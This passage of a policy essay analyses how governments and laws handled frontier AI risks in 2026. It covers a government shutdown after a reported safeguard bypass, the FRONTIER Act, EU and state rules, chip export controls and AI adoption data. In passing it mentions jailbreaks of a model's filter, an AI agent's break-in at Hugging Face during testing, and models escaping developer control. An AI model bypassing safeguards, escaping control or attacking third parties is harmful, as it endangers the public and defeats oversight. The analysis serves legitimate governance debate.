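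The government's best defence is that it had to act before anyone knew how far the bypass went. A technique that exposes a few minor flaws on Friday might expose serious ones by Monday, and a hosted model can go back online once the danger has passed. Politico quoted an unnamed senior official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. The need to act early would justify a pause of a few days, but it is harder to see how it justifies 19 days unless officials had evidence they have never disclosed.

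Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

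The models returned in an odd order. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable stayed unavailable for another five days. This makes sense if officials trusted the Mythos users more than the public, but less sense if the real concern was nationality, since American citizens could not use Fable either.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

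On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports about 20 approved customers. OpenAI's launch announcement described the arrangement in milder terms, saying that the government had asked for a limited preview and that the company had told it about the partners' participation. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

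OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The preview also held back Terra and Luna, the cheaper models in Sol's family, although OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. It is hard to justify delaying Terra on capability alone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, so the government's request had been in effect for 12 days.

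The formal framework that the order called for did not exist yet. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials discussed it with large technology companies.

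One detail that got out, reported by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, is that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. This would spare small developers a review they may not be able to afford, but these are the models for which advance review is most useful. The government can have a hosted model switched off after release, as it did in June, but it can't do this to downloaded weights. GLM-5.3 also shows that a cheap, open model is not necessarily safe.

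By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the AI review framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours big companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold for review cannot tell whether to plan for a month's delay. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

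Developers have kept releasing frontier models since then, including GPT-6 Cyber and Fable 5.2 in November, so the review, whatever it involves, has not stopped companies from replacing their models every few months. The government also now helps review applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme as part of the ordinary admissions process.

### Voluntary, or licensing by another name?

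In July an administration official denied to CNBC that the government gives "approvals for AI releases" and said the companies were participating voluntarily. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, the government must now explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. One source expected the new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to give the White House control over which companies could use new models.

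The critics make their fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Its author, Adam Conner, a vice-president at the centre, also wrote the October article. Conner argues that the programme is "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main rival's product. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, summarised the complaint about GPT-5.6 as "No law. No process. No oversight."

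Both sides are partly right. A licensing system usually makes it illegal to release a product without permission, and no American law does that for AI models. But the administration has a credible threat. It can ask for a delay, and a company that refuses knows that officials can switch off its product at an hour or two's notice. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed out of fear, and the company had its own reasons to be cautious. Still, the administration had just used that power, so its request was hard to treat as optional.

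The threat may also discourage cooperation. Anthropic let the US government and others test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent the shutdown. If early testing does not assure a developer that the rules will stay the same after release, the developer gains less by sharing its model early, and it may worry that whatever it shares will be used to justify the next order.

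The charge of favouritism is harder to assess because outsiders have no standard for comparing the decisions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one political party, but not the other, use a new model before an election. An official could also hold up one company's model while its competitor's goes on sale. Unpublished rules would make both easy. Suspicion is natural because the administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate Pentagon dispute. But Fable was on the market with a reported bypass and GPT-5.6 was not, so the harsher treatment of Anthropic does not prove a grudge. Conner also accepts that another administration might have acted the same way.

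Some of the administration's allies have a different objection to the scheme, which applies to any slow review, even a fair one. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington about Mythos. Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark.

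It is reasonable for the government to keep its benchmark questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do badly on them and attackers would learn which skills officials worry about. But it can still publish what level of danger justifies a delay, how long a delay may last and how to contest one. The companies have asked for roughly this. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI treated the preview as a temporary step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

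### Who would decide, and on what test

The main alternatives differ in who makes the decision and whether it comes before a release, after it, or only once someone has been harmed.

| Approach | Who decides | On what test | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US action in June 2026 | Commerce Department and White House | Unpublished | Private negotiation |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final |
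| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | Right to be heard, then the EU's courts |
| State transparency laws | The developer | Its own published safety framework | None needed to release; courts rule on penalties |
| Private certification | A certifier licensed by the government | The certifier's approved standards | Another certifier, or release without a certificate |
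| Liability | A court, after harm | Whether the developer is legally to blame | A higher court |

All of these need a way to tell serious safeguard failures from trivial ones, and in June there was no agreed scale. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little skill it needs and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. The scale would have given officials and the company specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, but someone independent needs to do the scoring because the scale is written by the companies it applies to.

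### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill grew out of a larger draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. Most of its duties fall on rich developers and increase with size.

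A bipartisan bill would set national rules for large AI developers. A "large" developer, which has taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI, would have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "very large" one, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough, including for models that only its own staff used. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin explained in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill aims to cover a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone.

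None of this requires developers to get permission to release a model. A separate part of the bill lets the commerce secretary stop a release by suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

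On the public evidence, the Amazon report fell far short of that threshold, though the bill's wording leaves some room for argument. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which suggests that Anthropic could have defended itself by pointing to Opus 4.8. But a separate exception for information that is already public applies only when the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. A court might have to decide whether a developer can defend itself by showing that another AI model would have given the same help.

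The secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, before making the full finding. If the danger is too urgent for advance notice, the secretary must explain why in writing. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order can last up to 45 days, and courts can review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it.

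If the bill had been law on 12 June and the secretary had issued such an order, Anthropic could have applied that day for a hearing and for the order's withdrawal.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Congress receives the order | 15 June |
| Secretary answers the request to withdraw it | 26 June |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 12 July |
| Order lapses, if no final order replaces it | 19 July |

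Fable came back on 1 July, so the bill's timetable would have guaranteed Anthropic only one answer before then, from the same official who had shut the model down. The bill therefore protects less against a short, mistaken shutdown than its long list of safeguards suggests. It would help more by requiring the secretary to write down a preliminary basis for the shutdown and open the evidence to the company at a hearing, which would have made it much more embarrassing to act on a vague or trivial concern.

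The secretary could also have issued a narrower order. The bill allows restrictions that target particular uses, groups of people or missing safeguards, so Commerce could have suspended only Fable's security work until Anthropic had improved the filter. Millions of customers who used Fable for unrelated tasks, such as spreadsheets, would have kept their access.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on those grounds. This provision is aimed most directly at preventing a repeat of June, but an administration might avoid it by giving a different reason. The June letter cited national security without specifying the danger, and next time the administration could claim that the problem was foreign access and that no catastrophe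 was imminent. Courts would then have to determine its real motive.

Unlike an export control on foreign customers, the emergency power also covers a company's internal use and development, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containment.

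The Atlantic Council article proposes a simpler check, under which the Commerce Department could restrict a released model only after CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, had made a written finding. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days without new evidence. Separating the testers from the enforcers seems wise, but CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and a 30-day limit would not have shortened a 19-day shutdown. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so could lead to an order against them.

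### Europe's powers and the states' disclosure laws

The European Union wrote its powers into law before it needed them. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The testers can get access to the model through an API, or even to its source code.

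If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers have a right to be heard and can challenge a formal decision in the EU's courts. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks before release, send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and tell it about serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Unlike under the American voluntary approach, a company can read in advance what happens if it declines.

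The Commission could not have ordered anything in June 2026, because these enforcement powers under the Act took effect only on 2 August. If they had applied, the Commission could have asked for Amazon's report and tested Fable before deciding, which would probably have avoided a needless recall. The procedure is much less suited to an emergency than to an uncertain risk, because requests, tests and replies can take weeks. If the bypass had really made serious attacks possible, the Commission's response would have been slow.

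California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

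Neither law lets an official block a release, so neither would have kept Fable off the market or brought it back. In June, California's law could at most have let people compare Anthropic's conduct with its published promises. That comparison is useful when a company has broken its promises, but nobody alleged that Anthropic had. The laws would help more if a developer hid a serious incident.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Developers would have a single set of rules, but if federal officials enforced them laxly, a state could no longer respond with stricter ones. Its attorney general could still sue over breaches of the federal rules.

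### Regulating companies instead of models

A rule about dangerous models must define which models it covers. Legislators have usually done this by training compute, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is the wrong target. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power to reason after a user asks a question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the threshold.

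Even counting the operations is difficult. States would have to decide whether a developer should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. They would also have to decide whether a more efficient successor designed by a covered model is itself covered. States could reach different answers, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

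Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. The regulator could examine everything these companies do, including how they guard their algorithms and whether an insider could sabotage their safety systems. They think the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, should be to help the public and the government understand the risks before anything goes wrong. The Hugging Face break-in supports this broader oversight.

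A regulator like this would already have known in June how Anthropic tested its safeguards, so it could have judged Amazon's report within a day or two. But the proposal covers whom to regulate and leaves open what the regulator may order. The regulator would have needed something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to stop a release, with limits to prevent its needless use.

A spending threshold works best while only big spenders build dangerous models. Toner's argument about falling costs applies here too, because a company that copies last year's capability for a tenth of the price may never reach the threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses both spending and computation. It assigns its heaviest duties by spending but covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its regulator may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let someone build an equally dangerous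 model with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, also proposed a voluntary system of regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers could decline to join, but only certified ones would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

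Private certifiers could probably pay for better technical staff than a government office and update their standards faster, but they could also compete for customers by being lenient. Ball relies on the government to take away a bad certifier's licence, but officials may not notice until something has gone wrong. The protection also removes one of the developer's reasons to go beyond the minimum.

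The FRONTIER Act also relies on private experts, but it would protect them, rather than developers, from lawsuits. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier, which would be protected unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had warned the developer and been ignored. Developers would remain liable, so they would still have a reason to be careful. But verifiers might approve models too easily, since victims could rarely sue them.

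A certificate would not have protected Fable from the Commerce Department in June, because it only protects companies from lawsuits. But it might have helped indirectly, because an independent certifier could have told officials within hours whether the Amazon technique was serious, and they would have trusted its judgment more than Anthropic's.

### Liability after harm

The remaining option is to let developers release what they like and make them pay for any damage. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case does not depend on a list of covered models or on officials understanding the technology better than the laboratories do. A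 judge hears evidence from both sides, and the loser can appeal.

Under a liability regime, Fable would have stayed online in June, because nobody had reported any harm from the bypass and there was nothing to sue over. That looks like the right result, but Fable would also have stayed online if the bypass had been dangerous, because a court normally acts only after the damage or when someone can show that it is close. California filed its case four months after the break-in, and by then OpenAI had replaced the models it was selling that summer.

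The threat of a lawsuit can still change a company's behavior in advance, since a company that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a good reason to isolate them. That incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. A developer worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it. Liability therefore gives the strongest incentives for harms like the Hugging Face attack, which a company can survive and a court can trace to its source. After a pandemic or a lasting loss of control, there may be no solvent defendant left to sue, so someone has to be able to stop a release that could cause such harm.

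## Access across borders

American companies build most of the strongest AI models, so when the US government restricts one, it also limits what hospitals, banks and ministries in other countries can use. How exposed those users are depends on what they get from abroad: chips, rented computing, a hosted model or model weights.

| Layer | Who can cut it off | How fast | What users keep |
|---|---|---|---|
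| Chips | Governments that license exports, mainly the US | New sales stop when a rule takes effect | Chips already delivered, for years |
| Cloud computing | The data centre's operator, or a government that controls its chips | Minutes for an operator, days or more for a new rule | Whatever they have copied elsewhere |
| Hosted models | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Hours | Past answers |
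| Weights | The developer, but only before release | At once for future versions, never for copies | The model itself |

The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours, but chip controls work much more slowly. Suppose imports would double a country's stock of AI chips every year. If all imports stop for 18 months, the country ends up with about 35% of the computing power it would have had (1 ÷ 2^1.5). If smuggling and domestic chips replace half of the lost imports, the figure is about 68%. A ban can therefore delay the next large model without stopping people from running existing ones.

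A cloud company can lock out a customer as quickly as a model developer can. According to RUSI, Microsoft has tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court if a government ever orders it to suspend its services in Europe. The promise offers some protection, but a customer could be offline for weeks before the case ended unless a judge quickly put the order on hold.

### From the diffusion rule to the defence bill

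In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, though approved companies could get more. The rule also controlled exports of the most capable closed models' weights. Critics said it insulted friendly countries and would send them to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

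The new administration preferred to make deals. In November 2025, for example, it authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. An executive order in July 2025 also created a programme to export American AI to allies in packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with loans and guarantees. The aim is to make American technology the easiest choice, and buying a package makes the buyer dependent on American suppliers for several layers of its AI systems.

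The administration was fairly lenient with China as well. It allowed Nvidia, case by case, to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell chips. It also suspended a 2025 rule that would have extended export restrictions from blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, prolonged that suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

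Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened policy again. It requires a data centre to have a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. BIS (2026) says the rule closes a way around the limits on shipping chips, and credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

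The same rule brings back part of what the administration scrapped in 2025. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. But law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parents. A Thai company may therefore have to wait for permission to build a data centre in Thailand that a qualifying American rival could build without waiting. This makes diversion easier to police but makes owning computing infrastructure harder for these countries.

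Congress now wants to put more of the chip policy into law. The annual defence bill, published on 8 December as the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes language from three separate export bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Four days earlier, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described their terms:

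- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, mainly from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

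The ban on Blackwell chips would change who decides on sales more than what China can buy, since the case-by-case sales had gone no further than the H200. A president could no longer trade Blackwell chips away in a negotiation. The MATCH Act matters more in the long run, because a country that can't buy or repair chipmaking machines will struggle to replace imported chips with its own. But negotiators softened the act so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

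On 9 December these measures had not yet become law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but individual provisions can still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure. This time the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved the additions, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's view that his support was significant.

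Smuggling is the main reason to doubt how well any of these rules work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Tracking would help to find diverted chips, but someone would still have to recover them or switch them off.

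### Plans for independence

The June shutdown gave other governments a good reason to want AI that Washington couldn't withdraw. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies soon afterwards at a G7 summit in Evian. But according to RUSI, they didn't discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package. It includes an open-source strategy to develop European AI tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure for frontier models. The EU was already planning up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The British government had earlier promised to expand public computing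 for AI twentyfold by 2030.

These plans reduce dependence on foreign models more than dependence on foreign chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. An order from Washington could not suddenly cut off a British model trained on it, but Britain would still need foreign chips to build the next one. This is an improvement, because a government can prepare for a slow shortage of chips much more easily than for the sudden loss of a model.

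A national model is also more useful as a backup than as a replacement. A country that relied all year on a national model 80% as useful as the best American one would lose the equivalent of 73 days' use of the better model. If it used the American model instead and had no substitute during a 19-day shutdown, it would lose 19 days, and keeping the national model on standby would recover about 15 of them. The actual loss in June was smaller because other American models stayed online. The case for independence is stronger if shutdowns become longer or if an interruption could stop something vital, such as a power grid.

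Many countries had started on their own models before June. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026, and RUSI also lists SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in India, and Falcon and ALLaM in the Gulf. Local language and culture are reason enough to build such models, so not all of them are reactions to the shutdown. Some are built on foreign open-weight models. Singapore's national programme, for instance, uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't revoke the copies Singapore already has, but it could stop publishing the weights of new models.

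### Security and the pull of Chinese models

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China argued for tighter restrictions. China has excellent engineers but can't make frontier chips in the quantity or quality it wants. The committee argues that this leaves China with weaker chips, a dependence on foreign cloud computing, and models that lag behind. In its view, the controls work but have too many gaps.

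The opposing argument is that restrictions send customers looking for other suppliers, and Chinese companies are ready to serve them. RUSI expects the June episode to make countries in the Global South more reluctant to rely on closed American models, and notes that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Another congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warned that open models let China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power, according to The News.

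Chinese open models are popular. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Hugging Face figures showing that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads over six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and a company may serve millions of customers from a single download. The figures also leave out closed models, the kind most American developers sell.

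It is harder to show that restrictions caused this popularity. The best evidence comes from a November report on American companies by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises its examples:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.
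- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing costs.

The report also says that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. In a recent independent ranking, the top American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

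All three companies are American and could buy American models, and the committees began investigating them in April, before the shutdown. The companies chose Chinese models for their cost, ease of customisation and good performance, so restrictions can't explain these cases, and lifting them would not bring the companies back to American models. Foreign users have the same reasons to choose Chinese models and also fear losing access to American ones, so restrictions probably add to a trend that began with price. The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it targets. Denying chips to a Chinese laboratory doesn't take a model away from anyone in Brazil, but requiring licences for Brazil's own chip imports, or switching off a model Brazilians use, might well lead them to switch to other suppliers.

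The chairmen compare Chinese AI with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about tracking, since a company can adapt and rename a model until its customers don't know where it came from. It is a weaker guide to how hard replacement would be. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That is far less disruptive than removing radios from towers across the country.

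The report mixes two other dangers that need different remedies. One comes from using Chinese models. Researchers found that some of them wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The other comes from attackers who use these models. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, an attacker broke into several large banks in South Korea with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding Airbnb to use Qwen would not stop such an attacker.

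The most promising of the report's 12 recommendations is to build competitive American open models, because that addresses the reason companies chose Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill with a similar aim. The chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. Anysphere's case is a good argument for both. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The security expert Mark Montgomery predicted in an interview that companies would otherwise ignore security to save money (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

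China could restrict access too. The chairmen note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Countries that move from American models to Chinese ones may still be vulnerable to a foreign government's restrictions.

### Sharing AI with poorer countries

Benefit sharing means deliberately passing on some of AI's gains to countries that don't build it. It can take the form of money, free use of hosted models, computing power or support for local models. Supporters think this is fair because people in poor countries face many of the risks of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, and get little of the profit. It may also serve the giver's interests, since a government with reliable access has less reason to turn to a rival supplier and might accept safety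 rules in exchange.

Nuclear technology is the usual precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons could expect help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. But in 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips donated for crop research could just as easily run a hacking model, and published model weights are even harder to supervise than a reactor.

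A donor can reduce this risk by offering a hosted model, which it can monitor and withdraw. But this control also makes the gift unreliable. A health ministry that builds its clinics' work around free access could lose it after an election in the donor country, or find that the donor wants a vote at the United Nations in return. If the donor gives weights and chips instead, the ministry is more independent but the donor has less control. A sensible compromise might combine hosted access, a guaranteed notice period and an older open model that the ministry can run itself if the service stops.

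Public computing is another way to share access to AI. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, partly to give poorer countries computing power. India's national scheme offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip per hour. India decides who may use the chips but still has to import them.

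Free access may change little where people can't use it. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. If 60% of a country's clinics have reliable electricity and internet, and half of those have staff trained to use a medical model, only 30% of all clinics can benefit, even if the model is free. Having trained staff in 80% of the connected clinics would raise that share to 48%, but a more capable model would not change it.

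Access can come before everything else is in place. A Kenyan health charity adapted Meta's open Llama model to Swahili to answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. The result, UlizaLlama, is far less capable than frontier models, but it works in a language its users speak, and they need only a phone to use it.

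## Evidence on how fast organisations take up AI

Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot within minutes, and in September 2026 OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At about the same time, a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The first figure counts people worldwide, the second counts firms in one country, and neither measures how much AI has changed anyone's work, so the gap between them doesn't prove that institutions are slow to adopt AI.

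Uptake of AI can be measured by how many people have used it, how many organisations use it, how many hours of work involve it, or how much it changes output or profit. These measures are easy to confuse. People who stress capability tend to cite the number of users, while those who stress adoption cite productivity and profit, so both sides can have their facts right and still disagree about whether uptake is fast.

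### Workers who use AI

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated page of survey results, covers American employees. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the population. In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. The adoption rate therefore depends heavily on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but only 8% to 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup compares.

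The Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey, finds somewhat higher weekly use, partly because it counts anyone who used generative AI even once in the past week. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, weekly use rose from 28.2% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports from the same survey that the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks.

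### Organisations that use AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

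In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function, which by itself raised the share counted as users to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's summary of the Census data, gives 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. These figures count a firm as a user whether it has automated its billing or only drafts its advertisements with a chatbot. At that pace, nearly every American business would use AI in this broad sense within ten years.

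Large companies are more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

Estimates of AI adoption can differ more between surveys than they rise in a year. The table combines figures for late 2025 from Allen and from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

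| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Firms whose executives said they used AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

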